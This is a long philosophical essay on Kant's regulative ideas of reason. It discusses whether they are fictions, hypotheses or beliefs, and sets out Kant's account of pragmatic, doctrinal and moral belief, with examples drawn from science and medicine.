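In his deduction of the ideas, Kant argues that if proceeding as if the ideas had objects always extends our empirical knowledge and brings it closer to a system, and can never conflict with experience, then proceeding in this way is a necessary maxim (A671/B699). But a maxim can be useful and harmless without being necessary, because another might serve as well. Kant replies that we can think of complete unity only by giving it an object, which we then picture as an intelligent cause (A681/B709). This may be true of some people, but a physicist can look for a single theory of all the forces without picturing anyone who devised it. The deduction also depends on the premise that the ideas can do no harm.

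### Lazy and perverse reason

Kant admits that ideas do harm when we use them constitutively, and he describes two ways this happens. One is lazy reason, the mistake of the philosopher who explains personal identity by a simple soul and looks no further. We make the same mistake in theology when we explain the position of a mountain range by God's wisdom and do not look for the physical causes. Kant thinks we can avoid it by regarding the whole of nature as purposive in accordance with universal laws, rather than just a few convenient cases such as mountains or animals. No arrangement then has a special claim to have come from God, so we have to look for the physical causes of each one (A691–2/B719–20).

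The second error is perverse reason, in which we do things in the wrong order (A692–3/B720–1). We should study nature and see how much purposive unity we find in it. Instead, we start with a designer, imagine him as a kind of human being, and force his supposed purposes on nature. In 1784 the French writer Jacques-Henri Bernardin de Saint-Pierre suggested that melons have ribs because nature meant families to share them. If he had begun with the plant, he would have asked how the ribs grow. Kant adds that perverse reason undermines the argument for God that it is supposed to support, because a theologian who wants to infer a designer from the purposes in nature cannot first use the designer to establish that there are purposes.

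### Can the regulative use do harm?

Kant claims that the idea of a supreme intelligence, used only regulatively, can always benefit us and "can never injure" reason (A687/B715). At worst, we expect a purpose and find only a physical cause, so we lose some additional unity but keep the physical explanation. He adds that an anatomist may be wrong about the purpose of a particular organ, but nobody can prove that an organ has no purpose at all (A688/B716).

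The assumption may still do harm. If nothing could ever count against it, an investigator has no way to know when to give it up. Some cave fish have the remains of eyes that cannot see. A biologist who assumes that everything in an animal has a use may spend years looking for the use of these eyes, when the better explanation is that the fish descend from ancestors that could see. She need not form any false belief, but she will have wasted her time and may have neglected the right question.

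The rule about the soul carries a greater risk. Kant says that "nothing but advantage" can come of it, partly because it keeps laws about bodies out of our explanations of mental life (A683/B711). But we cannot explain why Molaison lost his ability to remember events without mentioning the operation on his brain. Kant criticises those who believe in an immaterial soul for neglecting the physical causes of what happens in the mind (A690/B718), yet an investigator who followed his rule as he states it would neglect them too.

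The principle of continuity is the hardest case for Kant because he admits that what it describes does not exist, whereas we merely do not know whether the ideas of the soul and God have corresponding objects. He says that species in nature really are separate, since otherwise there would be infinitely many intermediate species between any two, which is impossible (A661/B689). Yet just before this, he had argued that the principle must rest on a law of continuity in nature, because it might otherwise lead us down a path contrary to nature's own (A660/B688). If species are separate, the principle seems to lead us down such a path.

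Kant could answer that the rule tells us only to look for closer relationships, not to expect an endless series of them. He says the rule does not specify how far to look. He also criticises the idea, which he credits to Leibniz and the naturalist Charles Bonnet, that all creatures form a continuous ladder, objecting that the rungs we observe are much too far apart (A668/B696).

Used in this cautious way, the rule can be fruitful. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table of the elements, and chemists later found elements that filled them. But the rule fails between nitrogen and oxygen. No element lies between them, because nitrogen atoms have seven protons, oxygen atoms have eight, and the number of protons is always whole. A chemist who knows this should stop looking. The regulative use of continuity is therefore harmless only to someone who is prepared to let what she learns about a particular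 subject override it. Kant's claim that it can never do harm is too strong, and so is the deduction that relies on that claim.

### Organisms

Kant returned to these questions in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, the first part of the book is about aesthetic judgement and the second is about the role of purposes in natural science. In the introduction, Kant assigns the search for unity among the laws of nature to reflecting judgement. In reflecting judgement, we have a particular case and look for a concept or law that covers it, whereas in determining judgement we already have the concept or law and apply it to the case (5:179).

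Kant also makes it clearer that when we assume nature is suited to our understanding, we prescribe a law to our own judgement and not to nature (5:185–6). That is why we are pleased when we manage to unite several laws under one, as if we had been lucky (5:184). McLaughlin notes that in an unpublished draft of the introduction, Kant also promised to justify the assumption that there are purposes in nature itself, and that he never did.

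Organisms seem to call for that stronger assumption. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we understand mechanical causes as working from the parts of a thing to the whole, but in an organism the whole also seems to determine the parts. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive (5:371–2). Kant says that every part of an organism is both an end and a means (5:376). We know of only one way a whole can come before its parts, which is for someone to plan a thing and make the parts to fit the plan. We therefore think of organisms by analogy with things that people design. The analogy is remote, because organisms, unlike watches, repair themselves and reproduce (5:374).

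Kant denies that this entitles us to say that anyone designed them. The concept is a regulative one, which reflecting judgement uses to guide research (5:375). It differs from the ideas of God and the world as a whole in that we can see and touch the things it applies to, such as a tree, though we do not observe a purpose that produced them. Robert Boyle reported that William Harvey was led to the circulation of the blood by asking why the veins have valves that let blood through in only one direction. Harvey asked about a purpose and answered by describing how the blood moves, without having to establish that anyone had designed the valves.

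Kant went further and thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without any intention behind them (5:400). In 1859 Charles Darwin showed how parts that serve an organism can arise without a designer, because organisms with useful variations tend to leave more offspring. This counts against Kant's view that human beings will always need the analogy with design. It is a weaker objection to the regulative use of that analogy, because Kant also told naturalists to look for mechanical explanations as far as they could. Biologists still ask what a valve is for, and now expect the answer to include how it helped earlier animals survive.

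## Is a regulative idea a fiction, a hypothesis or a belief?

Albert Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and he died in 1955 without finding one. Kant would say that the idea of nature as one system can rightly guide such a search, but his readers disagree about what an inquirer assumes when she uses it. She may treat nature as one system although she knows that it is not, or she may know that it is one without knowing how far its unity extends. She may be testing the assumption that it is one, with no settled view, or she may believe it without evidence. Whether Einstein ought to have given up after twenty years depends partly on which of these positions he held.

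Strictly speaking, an idea is a concept, and concepts are neither true nor false, so the dispute is about propositions that we form with an idea, such as that there is a soul, or that the soul is a simple substance. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions about such a proposition. The first is whether we know it to be true, know it to be false, or know neither. The second is whether we pretend that it is true, conjecture that it is, or believe it. The answers limit each other, since nobody can reasonably believe what she knows to be false. But if we don't know whether a proposition is true, we can take any of the three attitudes towards it.

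Each side of this debate can quote Kant. He calls the ideas "heuristic fictions" (A771/B799), but he also says that the principles for ordering nature have objective validity. Hamid's *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition* (2023) lists several scholars who found Kant's account obscure or inconsistent, including the translator Norman Kemp Smith, who thought the whole first part of the Appendix extremely self-contradictory.

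### Useful falsehoods

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger addressed this question in *The Philosophy of "As If"*, which he drafted in the 1870s and published in 1911. He thought that people constantly reason from assumptions they know to be false, which he called fictions and distinguished from hypotheses. Someone who proposes a hypothesis hopes it is true and looks for observations that would verify it. Someone who uses a fiction justifies it by showing that it is useful.

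One of Vaihinger's examples of a fiction is treating a circle as a polygon with infinitely many tiny sides. We can cut any regular polygon into triangles that meet at its centre, so its area is half its perimeter multiplied by the distance from the centre to each side. For a circle of radius r, the perimeter is 2πr and the distance is r, so the area is ½ × 2πr × r, or πr². This answer is exactly right, although a circle has no straight sides and nobody expects to discover any. By contrast, Charles Darwin's claim that different species share ancestors is a hypothesis, because he meant it as a truth about the past, and fossils can count for or against it. Vaihinger thought that people easily forget the difference and come to treat a fiction as a hypothesis, and then as a dogma.

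Vaihinger read Kant's ideas of the soul, the world and God as fictions of this kind, and he collected the many passages where Kant writes "as if". His best evidence is the phrase "heuristic fictions". But in the same sentence, Kant says that we think the ideas only "problematically", and he calls a judgement problematic when we regard both asserting and denying it as merely possible (A74/B100). He also insists that nobody can prove that God does not exist. The proposition that God exists cannot be a fiction in Vaihinger's sense, because we do not know that it is false. Nor can it be a hypothesis in his sense, since no observation could verify it. Vaihinger's division has no place for propositions that we can neither verify nor refute, and these interested Kant most. Erich Adickes, who edited Kant's notes, published a book against Vaihinger's interpretation in 1927.

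A fictionalist reader of Kant need not claim to know that the ideas are false. Kraus, in *Kant's Ideas of Reason* (2025), takes fictionalists to hold that nothing corresponds to the ideas. Hoffer (2025), in *How to do things with ideas*, objects that they need only say it makes no difference to an inquiry whether the object exists. A detective may walk from the kitchen to the study as if she were the butler, to see how long it takes, without any view on whether he is guilty. Kraus (2025), in *Author Replies to the Comments by Hoffer, Tizzard, and Lewin*, accepts the weaker definition but asks why Kant would then have spoken of fictions at all.

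The difference matters to a biologist who studies an organ as if someone had designed it. On the weaker version, she can do this whether she is religious, undecided or an atheist. On Vaihinger's version, she would have to regard the designer as unreal, which Hoffer points out is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that she may believe in God on moral grounds.

Michelle Grier agrees with Vaihinger that we assume something false, but she does not think we choose to. On her reading, we can follow the rule of looking for further conditions only if we picture the complete series of conditions as already there, and we keep this picture even after we recognize it as an illusion. Vaihinger's mathematician can forget about the polygon once she has her result, but Grier's inquirer is more like someone who knows a stick is straight and still sees it as bent in water. Grier's best evidence is Kant's comparison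 with a mirror, where he calls the illusion indispensable (A644–5/B672–3), though the comparison leaves open whether an idea has a real object.

Kraus asks how an assumption that we recognise as illusory could oblige an inquirer to do anything. Hoffer answers that the obligation comes from the aim of finding unity, which also justifies adopting the fiction. Similarly, a singing teacher may tell a pupil to sing as if the sound came out of the top of her head. The pupil has to sing in tune because the music requires it, and she uses the image only because it helps. This seems a good answer, but it means that a fiction does not itself oblige anyone to do anything. If Einstein was using a fiction, his failures did not show that he had assumed anything false, and he had to ask only whether the search was still producing useful physics.

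### Something we know, but not how far

Thomas Wartenberg and James O'Shea argue that we know nature is systematic, but not to what extent or in what way. They can cite Kant's statement that we must presuppose the unity of nature as "objectively valid and necessary" (A651/B679), and they can explain why he calls this validity indeterminate. Hamid classes Wartenberg with those who limit the principles to scientific method, because Wartenberg connects the principles with constructing theories and testing their consequences.

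O'Shea starts from our knowledge that every event has a cause and that a cause produces its effect according to some law. There must therefore be particular laws of nature. We could not identify any of them if things had no similarities, so O'Shea concludes that nature must conform to Kant's principles at least to some degree. But the principle that every event has a cause does not guarantee that we can identify these laws, because there could be laws that never applied twice. The argument therefore needs a further premise.

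His conclusion also fits badly with Kant's statement that ideas have no constitutive use in theoretical knowledge. If we know that nature is orderly to some degree, we know something about nature. Wartenberg and O'Shea reply that the principle remains regulative because it is indeterminate. But the principle of causality also leaves open what causes a particular event, and Kant still calls it constitutive of experience. Kant does say that the principles for ordering nature refer to objects and not just to our way of arranging our knowledge. But as Willaschek has argued, we can assume something about objects without claiming to know it.

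Even if O'Shea were right, Einstein could not have learned much from him. Einstein would have known that nature has some unity, but not that gravity and electromagnetism belong to one theory. In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam united electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force instead. Someone who knows only that nature has unity somewhere does not know when to stop looking for it in a particular place.

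### Hypotheses that we never finish testing

Willaschek thinks we treat a principle as a very general hypothesis when we use it regulatively. He relies on Kant's statement that the hypothetical use of reason, in which we test an uncertain rule against its cases, is only regulative (A647/B675). For example, we can use the principle that different kinds belong to a common higher kind to derive the more specific hypothesis that two particular kinds do. If we find the higher kind, we confirm the specific hypothesis and give the principle some indirect support. We never fully verify the principle, because there are always more cases.

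Unlike the fictionalists, Willaschek can explain why it matters to an inquirer whether she succeeds. Each failed attempt should have made Einstein a little less confident that gravity and electromagnetism had a common theory, and the success of Glashow, Weinberg and Salam should make us a little more confident that different forces can be united.

But Kant does not always describe the principles as if evidence could count against them. He says that we go on presupposing a single basic power of the mind even after every attempt to find one has failed (A650/B678). Kraus also points out that Kant requires a hypothesis to be connected with something actually given in experience, and that he says explaining things in nature by an idea of reason "would thus be no explanation at all" (A772/B800). Willaschek can answer part of this, because Kant is objecting there to explaining an event by God or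 the soul, which is different from conjecturing that two kinds of salt have a common material. This answer does not help with the ideas of God and the soul, but Willaschek has since said that he never meant his account to cover them.

A hypothesis also has to be open to refutation, and the principle of continuity is refuted if we treat it as one. There is no element between nitrogen and oxygen, so it is false that there is an intermediate between any two kinds. A chemist can still sensibly look for intermediates elsewhere, but she is then following a rule that has exceptions, not testing a universal claim.

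### Belief for the sake of inquiry

Andrew Chignell argues that the right attitude towards regulative ideas and principles is belief in Kant's sense, which is firm assent that does not rest on evidence. Late in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant describes a doctor who must treat a patient in danger and settles on a diagnosis without being sure of it. He then says that, in studying nature, he knows of no guide to its unity except the presupposition that a highest intelligence has arranged everything wisely, and he calls his assent to this a doctrinal belief (A824–7/B852–5).

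This passage is the best evidence for Chignell's reading, because in it Kant says that he believes in God on theoretical grounds. But this belief is not a practical postulate, because it depends on the aim of investigating nature, which Kant considers important but not compulsory. Someone with no interest in science would not have this reason to believe, but she would still be subject to the moral law, on which the postulate rests.

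Kant adds that doctrinal belief is unstable, because difficulties in speculation often drive us away from it, although we always return to it (A827–8/B855–6). In the Appendix, he denies that we may use the idea of a supreme intelligence to assume that such a being is real (A681/B709), but someone who believes in God surely assumes that God is real. Chignell's reading therefore fits the passage on doctrinal belief better than it fits the Appendix.

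Kraus raises a related objection to Karl Schafer, who holds that reason commits us to the bare existence of something unconditioned, without any claim about what it is like. If the commitment is this bare, she argues, it is the same for every idea and cannot explain why a psychologist should use the idea of the soul rather than that of God. If we add that the unconditioned thing is a simple substance or a wise author, we come close to the knowledge of objects beyond experience that Kant denies us. She also objects that a belief may be justified by our aims and still be false, so such a belief cannot explain why Kant calls the principles objectively valid.

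Kraus suggests that those who defend belief derive the rules of inquiry from it. Hoffer thinks she has the order of justification wrong. On Hoffer's account, we are already committed to looking for unity, and we believe there is something to find because the search would otherwise be irrational. But a castaway can search for water without believing there is any, so the need to search supports belief only if something weaker, such as thinking success possible, is not enough to make the search rational.

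If Chignell is right, Einstein could sincerely have said he believed nature was unified, and he need not have lost confidence when his own attempts failed, since his belief did not rest on them. He would have had to give it up only if he learned that nature was not unified.

### Different answers for different ideas

Gabriele Gava argued in 2022 that no single answer covers every idea. He starts from a passage in which Kant compares two disputes (A740–1/B768–9). On whether the world had a beginning, both sides are wrong because they assume that the complete series of appearances is given, and it is not. On whether there is a God, Kant finds no such shared mistake. The opponents really contradict each other, though neither side can prove its case. Gava concludes that when we use the idea of the world as a given whole, we assume something we know to be false, whereas what we assume about God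 or the soul may be true.

The distinction between ideas we know to be false and ideas that may be true does not exactly match the distinction between the idea of the world and the other two. Kant's antinomies also include disputes about whether there are free actions and whether there is a necessary being. Kant allows that a free cause or a necessary being might complete a series of appearances without being an appearance itself. According to Gava, we know only that no given totality can consist entirely of appearances. He adds that we know the principle of continuity to be false if it means that there are infinitely many species between any two, because Kant calls this impossible (A661/B689).

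Gava seems right about Kant, who says that only the idea of the world leads to a contradiction when we take its object to be real (A673/B701). But we know that there is no given totality of appearances only if both of Kant's refutations in the antinomy succeed, and both are open to doubt. A reader who is not convinced by them can leave it open whether the world exists as a complete whole. On her view, we may not know that any of the three ideas lacks an object.

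Willaschek replied in the same year that regulative principles never require us to assume a complete series. Kant says that we must correct the principle before we can keep it (A508/B536). On Willaschek's reading, the corrected principle is that everything that has a condition has one we can discover. This goes further than the principle of causality, which implies that a broken window had a cause but not that we can find it. We do not know whether the corrected principle is true, so we can treat it as a hypothesis.

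He corrects the principle of continuity in the same way. He says we need only assume that we will be able to find an intermediate between any two species, however similar, and not that there are infinitely many species. This correction fails, because if there is always a species C between A and B, there is also one between A and C, and so on, which makes infinitely many. Kant can avoid the same result for the parts of a body, because he thinks they do not exist as separate things before we divide it. But he says that species are already separate. Gava's reading is better here, unless we regard continuity purely as an instruction to look for closer relationships.

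Willaschek now agrees that no single account fits every case, but he divides the cases differently. He treats principles as hypotheses, because they are propositions, and all three ideas as fictions. He counts God and the soul as fictions because the regulative use is directed at nature, and it is false that either is found there. This seems too quick, because a naturalist who proceeds as if nature had a wise author pictures that author as outside nature, and Kant holds that nobody can know this picture to be false.

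If Gava is right, what someone may think about an idea she uses depends on its content. A cosmologist who uses the idea of the world as a whole should not wonder whether the completed series really exists. A biologist who uses the idea of a designer may wonder whether the designer exists, and she may come to believe in one for other reasons.

### Conditions of having concepts

Hamid approaches the principles for ordering nature from the meaning of ordinary words. He defends an inferentialist reading, on which the content of a concept consists in the inferences it allows us to draw. If I judge that a ring is gold, I may infer that it is metal and that it will dissolve in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Someone who could draw no such inferences could still make the sound "gold" when she saw the ring, but she would not have the concept. Each inference depends on placing gold under a wider concept.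 We can also always divide a concept into narrower ones, as when we distinguish white gold from yellow. Hamid concludes that whenever we use a concept, we presuppose that things fall into wider and narrower kinds.

Hamid reads Kant as holding that we could not state facts without the relations between concepts that reason supplies. He therefore rejects the view, held by many interpreters, that we first establish facts with our senses and understanding and then use reason to arrange them. He follows Geiger here but leaves aside how much our concepts contribute to perception itself. He can explain why Kant calls reason's principles transcendental, and he can still call them regulative, since we cannot use them to determine what any particular object is like.

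The hardest text for Hamid comes at the end of the first part of the Appendix, where Kant describes the principles as maxims that serve an interest of reason (A666/B694). This is odd if we cannot have concepts without them, since one naturalist may favour a maxim more than another does. Hamid answers that Kant is describing a further use of the same principles in research, which depends on their more basic role in forming concepts. The answer is consistent, but it narrows what Hamid has shown. A child may know that dogs are animals and that some of them are spaniels without supposing that all her concepts belong to one system. She has what she needs to draw inferences, but Einstein was looking for much more.

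If Hamid is right, an inquirer can choose only how far to pursue the principles. She cannot decide against using them altogether, as she could with a fiction. Hamid also sets aside the ideas of the soul, the world and God, so his account does not address whether to believe in a wise author of nature.

### A horizon and a target

Kraus tries to keep what is right in two opposed traditions. The noumenalists, as she calls them, think that using ideas properly commits us to the existence of something beyond experience, and the fictionalists deny this. She calls her own view perspectivalist because she thinks we need ideas to cope with always seeing the world from a human point of view.

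Kraus thinks we use ideas in two ways. We use some to mark out an area within which we can make sense of things, which she calls a horizon. Suppose a patient's heart is racing. A doctor can treat this as an event in the body and measure the pulse. If the doctor also asks whether the patient is afraid, she has to connect the fear with the patient's memories and wishes as states of one mind. Kraus thinks we need the idea of the soul to describe the patient this way, although we never observe a soul and cannot claim that there is one.

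We also use ideas to think of a reality that is independent of us and that we aim to know. Kraus argues that without this thought, we could judge theories only by how coherent they are. When physicists replaced Newton's laws of motion with Einstein's, they thought they had come closer to the truth, not merely produced a neater system. She connects this thought with the idea of God, which gives us the notion of an intellect that would grasp things as they are, from no particular point of view.

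Tizzard (2025), in *Discussion of Katharina Kraus' Kant's Ideas of Reason*, asks whether Kraus's view is a modest form of noumenalism, since she seems to need an unconditioned reality to have an objective standard of truth. Kraus replies that she assumes things in themselves exist and make our knowledge true, but leaves open whether they are anything like what we picture by means of the ideas.

Hoffer objects to both halves of Kraus's account. He argues that if we could make no sense of mental life without the idea of the soul, the idea would be almost constitutive. He suggests that we use ideas to make things more intelligible, which is a matter of degree. He also doubts that the idea of the world marks out the area of physics, because Kant says that we need no idea to think of bodies in general and uses the idea of the world only to tell us to keep extending a series (A684–5/B712–13). Kraus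 answers that we can know particular things more or less completely, but that nature as a whole either is intelligible to us or is not. Even if this is true, it does not show that we need the idea of the soul in particular. A doctor can recognise fear before she has any thought of a complete unity of mental states, and she may understand her patient better once she looks for that unity.

Hoffer objects to the other half that nobody can use the idea of God as a standard, since we cannot compare a theory with what a perfect intellect would know. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory to Newton's partly because it correctly predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and they did not need the idea of God to see this. Kraus could reply that she is explaining what physicists meant by calling Einstein's theory closer to the truth, not how they found out that it was. The reply would be fair, but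 it gives an inquirer no new way to choose between theories.

### Expressing a commitment

Hoffer proposes that we use ideas to express our commitment to norms of inquiry, not to represent objects, whether real, possible or fictional. Similarly, a shopkeeper who says that the customer is always right is committing herself to a way of treating customers, not stating a theory about them, and we would miss the point if we showed her a customer who was wrong. Kraus reports that, on Hoffer's account, we use the idea of God to express the norm of thinking of nature as governed by a system of necessary laws, the idea of the world to express the norm of treating every series in space, time and causation as open to further extension, and the idea of the soul to express the norm of explaining someone's mental life by one enduring character.

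The strongest support for this view is Kant's statement that an idea is a "heuristic" concept, from which we learn how we ought to investigate objects of experience and not how any object is constituted (A671/B699). The hardest passage for it to explain is on the page before, where Kant says that an idea does have an object, though only an "object in the idea", through which we represent other objects in their systematic unity (A670/B698). This sounds like a special kind of representation. Hoffer could reply that we picture an object to express the commitment, as the shopkeeper pictures a customer who is never wrong.

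A believer, an agnostic and an atheist can all use the idea of a wise author of nature in this way, because they assert nothing about God by doing so. They can also argue about whether God exists without arguing about how to do biology. Hoffer's view shares this advantage with the weaker fictionalism he describes, but it does not require the inquirer to pretend.

Kraus worries that the norms then belong only to us, and that we still need to explain why they should work when we apply them to the world. She thinks we express a relation between ourselves and the world. She formulates it as an instruction to act as if the world could satisfy our norms, and then to go on investigating it. Hoffer himself accepts that if it is rational to apply the norms, we must have "an attitude of confidence" that reality is amenable to them.

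This concession matters because our confidence can be mistaken. The shopkeeper can follow her policy without expecting customers to be right, but someone who spends thirty years looking for a unified theory presumably thinks she has some chance of finding one. If she is wrong about this, she is wrong about nature, not only about which norms to follow. Hoffer can explain what Einstein was doing if he said that nature is one. To explain why Einstein did not give up, we also have to say what he thought his chances were and whether he was entitled to think so.

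## When did Kant allow belief without evidence?

Einstein thought there was a unified theory to find, though he could not show that there was. Near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in the chapter called the Canon of Pure Reason (A820–31/B848–59), Kant discusses what could justify such a belief. He uses "assent" as a general term for holding something to be true. Evidence usually justifies assent, but he thinks the needs of action sometimes can too.

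### Conviction and persuasion

Kant first asks whether other people could share my grounds for a judgement. I have conviction if my grounds would lead anyone who can reason to the same judgement, and persuasion if they lie only in my own character and I mistake them for facts about the object (A820/B848). For example, a father may be sure that his daughter played best in a music competition and point to her tone and timing, when he really thinks so because she is his daughter.

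He cannot tell this from how sure he feels, because persuasion and conviction can feel the same. Kant suggests that he put his grounds to other people and see whether they have the same effect on them. If the other listeners all preferred another player, he should suspect his own judgement. If they agree with him, he may presume that they are all responding to the same performance, though listeners from the same village may share his bias. He can also look for a cause in himself that explains his judgement without reference to how she played. Even after he finds it, she may still sound best to him, but he need no longer be deceived.

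### Opinion, belief and knowledge

Kant distinguishes three kinds of assent by whether their grounds are "objectively" and "subjectively" sufficient (A822/B850). The grounds of knowledge are sufficient in both ways. The grounds of opinion are sufficient in neither, and the person is aware of this. The grounds of belief are subjectively sufficient, but the person recognises that they are objectively insufficient.

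Kant says the terms "objectively sufficient" and "subjectively sufficient" are easy to understand and does not explain them, and scholars have argued about them ever since. Objectively sufficient grounds are roughly what we would call good evidence, but subjective sufficiency is harder to interpret. Chignell (2007), in *Belief in Kant*, holds that the phrase has two senses. For knowledge, it means that the person would cite good evidence if she reflected on her assent. For belief, it means that the assent serves some need or aim of hers. Höwing (2016), in *Kant on Opinion, Belief, and Knowledge*, objects that Kant never signals a double meaning, though he used the phrase for years.

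Höwing offers a simpler account, based on a passage in the handbook that Kant's pupil Jäsche compiled from his lecture notes (9:66). Grounds for knowledge require assent from everyone who has them. Anyone who sees a chair in my room, for example, must accept that it is there. Grounds for opinion permit assent without requiring it, as when an unreliable weather app forecasts rain. Grounds for belief require assent, but only from someone who has decided to act in a certain way. This fits Kant's remark that we may speak of belief only from a practical point of view (A823/B851), and it avoids reading one phrase in two senses.

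German philosophers before Kant usually defined belief as assent to what another person reports. Kant rejected this, because testimony can give us knowledge (9:68–9). Someone who has never visited Lisbon can know that an earthquake destroyed much of it in 1755.

Kant also does not regard belief as halfway between opinion and knowledge. An opinion can become knowledge as evidence accumulates, but belief in God cannot (8:141). Insole (2019), in *Free Belief*, points out that Kant calls it "altogether absurd" to say that God's existence is probable (20:299), since no evidence could bring us nearer to settling the matter. Kant likewise denies that an atheist could show God's existence to be unlikely.

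### The doctor

Kant's first kind of belief is pragmatic belief, which serves an aim that a person happens to have. His example is the doctor already mentioned, who must act without knowing what the illness is. The doctor looks at the symptoms and, finding no likelier explanation, judges that it is consumption (tuberculosis), but admits that another doctor might judge better (A823–4/B851–2). Kant's lectures add a merchant who needs to believe, not merely hold the opinion, that a deal will be profitable before he commits to it (9:67–8n).

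Once we adopt an aim, Kant argues, the conditions for achieving it become necessary for us. Treating the patient for consumption can cure him only if he has consumption, so the doctor assents to that diagnosis in treating him. A second doctor with the same evidence who was not treating the patient would have no reason to hold more than an opinion.

Even the first doctor probably does not need a firm belief in one diagnosis. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of consumption, a 35 per cent chance of bronchitis and a 25 per cent chance of emphysema. Consumption is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient probably does not have it. If she can give only one treatment, and each would work equally well against its own disease, she should treat him for consumption. She can do so decisively while believing only that this gives him the best chance. If bronchitis would kill him overnight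 and the other diseases would not, she should treat that first, although it is less likely. The probabilities and the dangers determine what she should do, and a firm belief in one diagnosis adds nothing. Chignell reaches much the same conclusion about Kant's example.

According to Gava's *Kant and Crusius on Belief and Practical Justification*, Marcus Willaschek reads Kant as allowing a belief to involve very little confidence, as long as it is enough to act on. This avoids the objection because the doctor then has a belief in Kant's sense, though most of us would not call it one.

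Chignell defends pragmatic belief with better examples. One, in the style of the American philosopher William James, is a mountain climber who can get home only by jumping across a chasm. He thinks he can probably make it, and he has read psychological research showing that he will succeed only if he is firmly convinced that he will. Unlike the doctor, he needs more than a judgement about his chances.

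Another example is a parent who finds an odd smell in the house after a weekend away. Her teenage son says it is incense. She knows that their relationship will suffer if she concludes that he takes drugs, or even if she suspends judgement, so Chignell thinks she may accept his word until she has much more evidence. This case is less convincing because she presumably also wants her son to be healthy, which gives her a reason to find out whether he takes drugs. If two of our aims favour different attitudes, an account of belief that starts from a single aim cannot settle which to adopt.

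### What would you bet?

Kant proposes betting as a test of how firmly somebody believes something (A824–5/B852–3). People often assert things as if they could not be wrong, but a bet unsettles them. A man may be willing to stake one ducat, a gold coin, but realise he might be mistaken when asked to stake ten. If we imagine staking the happiness of our whole life, we become very timid.

Kant doesn't say what the man would win, so suppose he wins one ducat if he is right, whatever he stakes, and cares only about his average gain. If he stakes s ducats and the probability that he is right is p, his average gain is p − (1 − p)s. This is positive only if p is greater than s / (s + 1). Staking 1 ducat therefore makes sense only if he thinks the probability is above 1/2, and staking 10 only if he thinks it is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If he accepts the first bet and refuses the second,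 his confidence lies between 1/2 and 10/11.

Suppose his confidence is 80 per cent. He expects to gain 0.6 ducats on average from the small bet and to lose 1.2 from the large one. The same confidence is therefore enough for only the small bet. This makes sense of Kant's remark that pragmatic belief has a degree, which may be large or small "according to differences in the interests at stake" (A825/B853).

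The result depends on the assumed odds. If he could win 10 ducats by staking 10, he would again need only a probability above 1/2, and a refusal might show only that he could not afford the loss. Stevenson (2003), in *Opinion, Belief or Faith, and Knowledge*, notes that someone may refuse to bet his last ducat even on very favourable terms, and doubts that we can always measure degrees of belief in numbers. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, adds that if a man who firmly believed something would bet on it, his refusal shows that he does not firmly believe it, but his acceptance does not show that he does, since he may simply enjoy gambling.

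The betting test suits pragmatic belief because the doctor's diagnosis has some probability and further observation could show whether he was right. Nobody could settle a bet about God's existence, at least in this life. Kant also denies that God's existence has a probability, so we could not work out fair odds. Nor does the size of a stake change how firmly the moral believer holds her belief, because it rests on a commitment that she must not trade for any prize. Merle nevertheless finds an implicit bet in Kant's account of moral belief, in which someone who declines to believe loses her own self as a rational being. This conveys how much Kant thinks depends on the belief, but a bet can't measure confidence if it has no odds and can't be settled.

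### Other planets and a wise author of nature

Kant's second kind of belief, doctrinal belief, concerns questions we cannot act on. His first example is life on other worlds. He would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if experience could settle the matter (A825/B853). Spacecraft have since visited every planet known in his lifetime and found no inhabitants.

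The fact that spacecraft could settle the question matters more than the lost bet. That other planets have inhabitants was an ordinary hypothesis, like the one about comets on hyperbolic paths, and Kant's confidence in it rested on analogy with the earth, which is weak evidence of the usual kind. He seems to have noticed this, since the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* classes the inhabitants of other planets as a matter of opinion because we could find out whether they existed if we could get close enough (5:467).

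His other example, a wise author of nature, fits the description better. Kant says that he must presuppose such an author to have a guide in studying nature. He argues similarly for a future life, since human beings have splendid abilities and too short a life to develop them (A827/B855). He declines to call either assumption a hypothesis. To offer God as a hypothesis that explains the world, he would need to know more about what such a cause would be like. By calling these assumptions beliefs, he claims less about their objects while still expressing firm confidence in the guidance that the ideas give.

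The assumption of a designer is necessary only for someone who knows of no other way to achieve her aim, and Chignell notes that evolutionary theory may now give biologists another way. If it does, a naturalist who believed in a designer only for the sake of her research has lost her justification, though she has not learned that there is no designer.

Scholars disagree about how much doctrinal belief can justify. *Kant's Doctrinal Belief in God* observes that the notion appears explicitly only in the Canon. Chignell thinks it continues elsewhere under other names, such as "acceptance", and concludes that Kant allowed theoretical reasoning to justify firm assent about things in themselves, as long as the assent was not claimed as knowledge. But Kant later says that only moral belief is belief "in the proper sense" (9:72n). If Chignell is right, Kant left much more room for metaphysics than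 most readers suppose, but there is little evidence that he continued to want this.

### Moral belief

Unlike pragmatic and doctrinal beliefs, which depend on aims that we could give up, moral belief depends on an aim that Kant thinks nobody may give up. He argues that we must obey the moral law in every respect, and that this requirement is consistent with all our other ends only if there is a God and a future life (A828/B856). The next section examines this argument, which relies on the idea of the highest good, the state of affairs in which people are virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue.

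Kant claims that the believer here can be certain that nobody knows of any other condition, rather than merely knowing of none herself. He infers that nothing can shake her belief, because giving it up would mean abandoning her moral principles and becoming, in his words, "abhorrent in my own eyes" (A828/B856).

Such certainty is personal in one respect. I should say "I am morally certain that there is a God", not "It is morally certain that there is a God" (A829/B857). Kant says that anyone who knew there was a God would be the very man he had long been looking for, since that man could teach the rest of us. A moral believer cannot do that. Höwing infers that the grounds for her belief require assent only from those who have decided to follow the moral law. Chignell holds that they are sufficient for every moral agent. These views differ less than they seem to, because if Kant is right about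 morality, everyone ought to make that decision, but an argument from what it commits us to will not persuade someone who hasn't made it.

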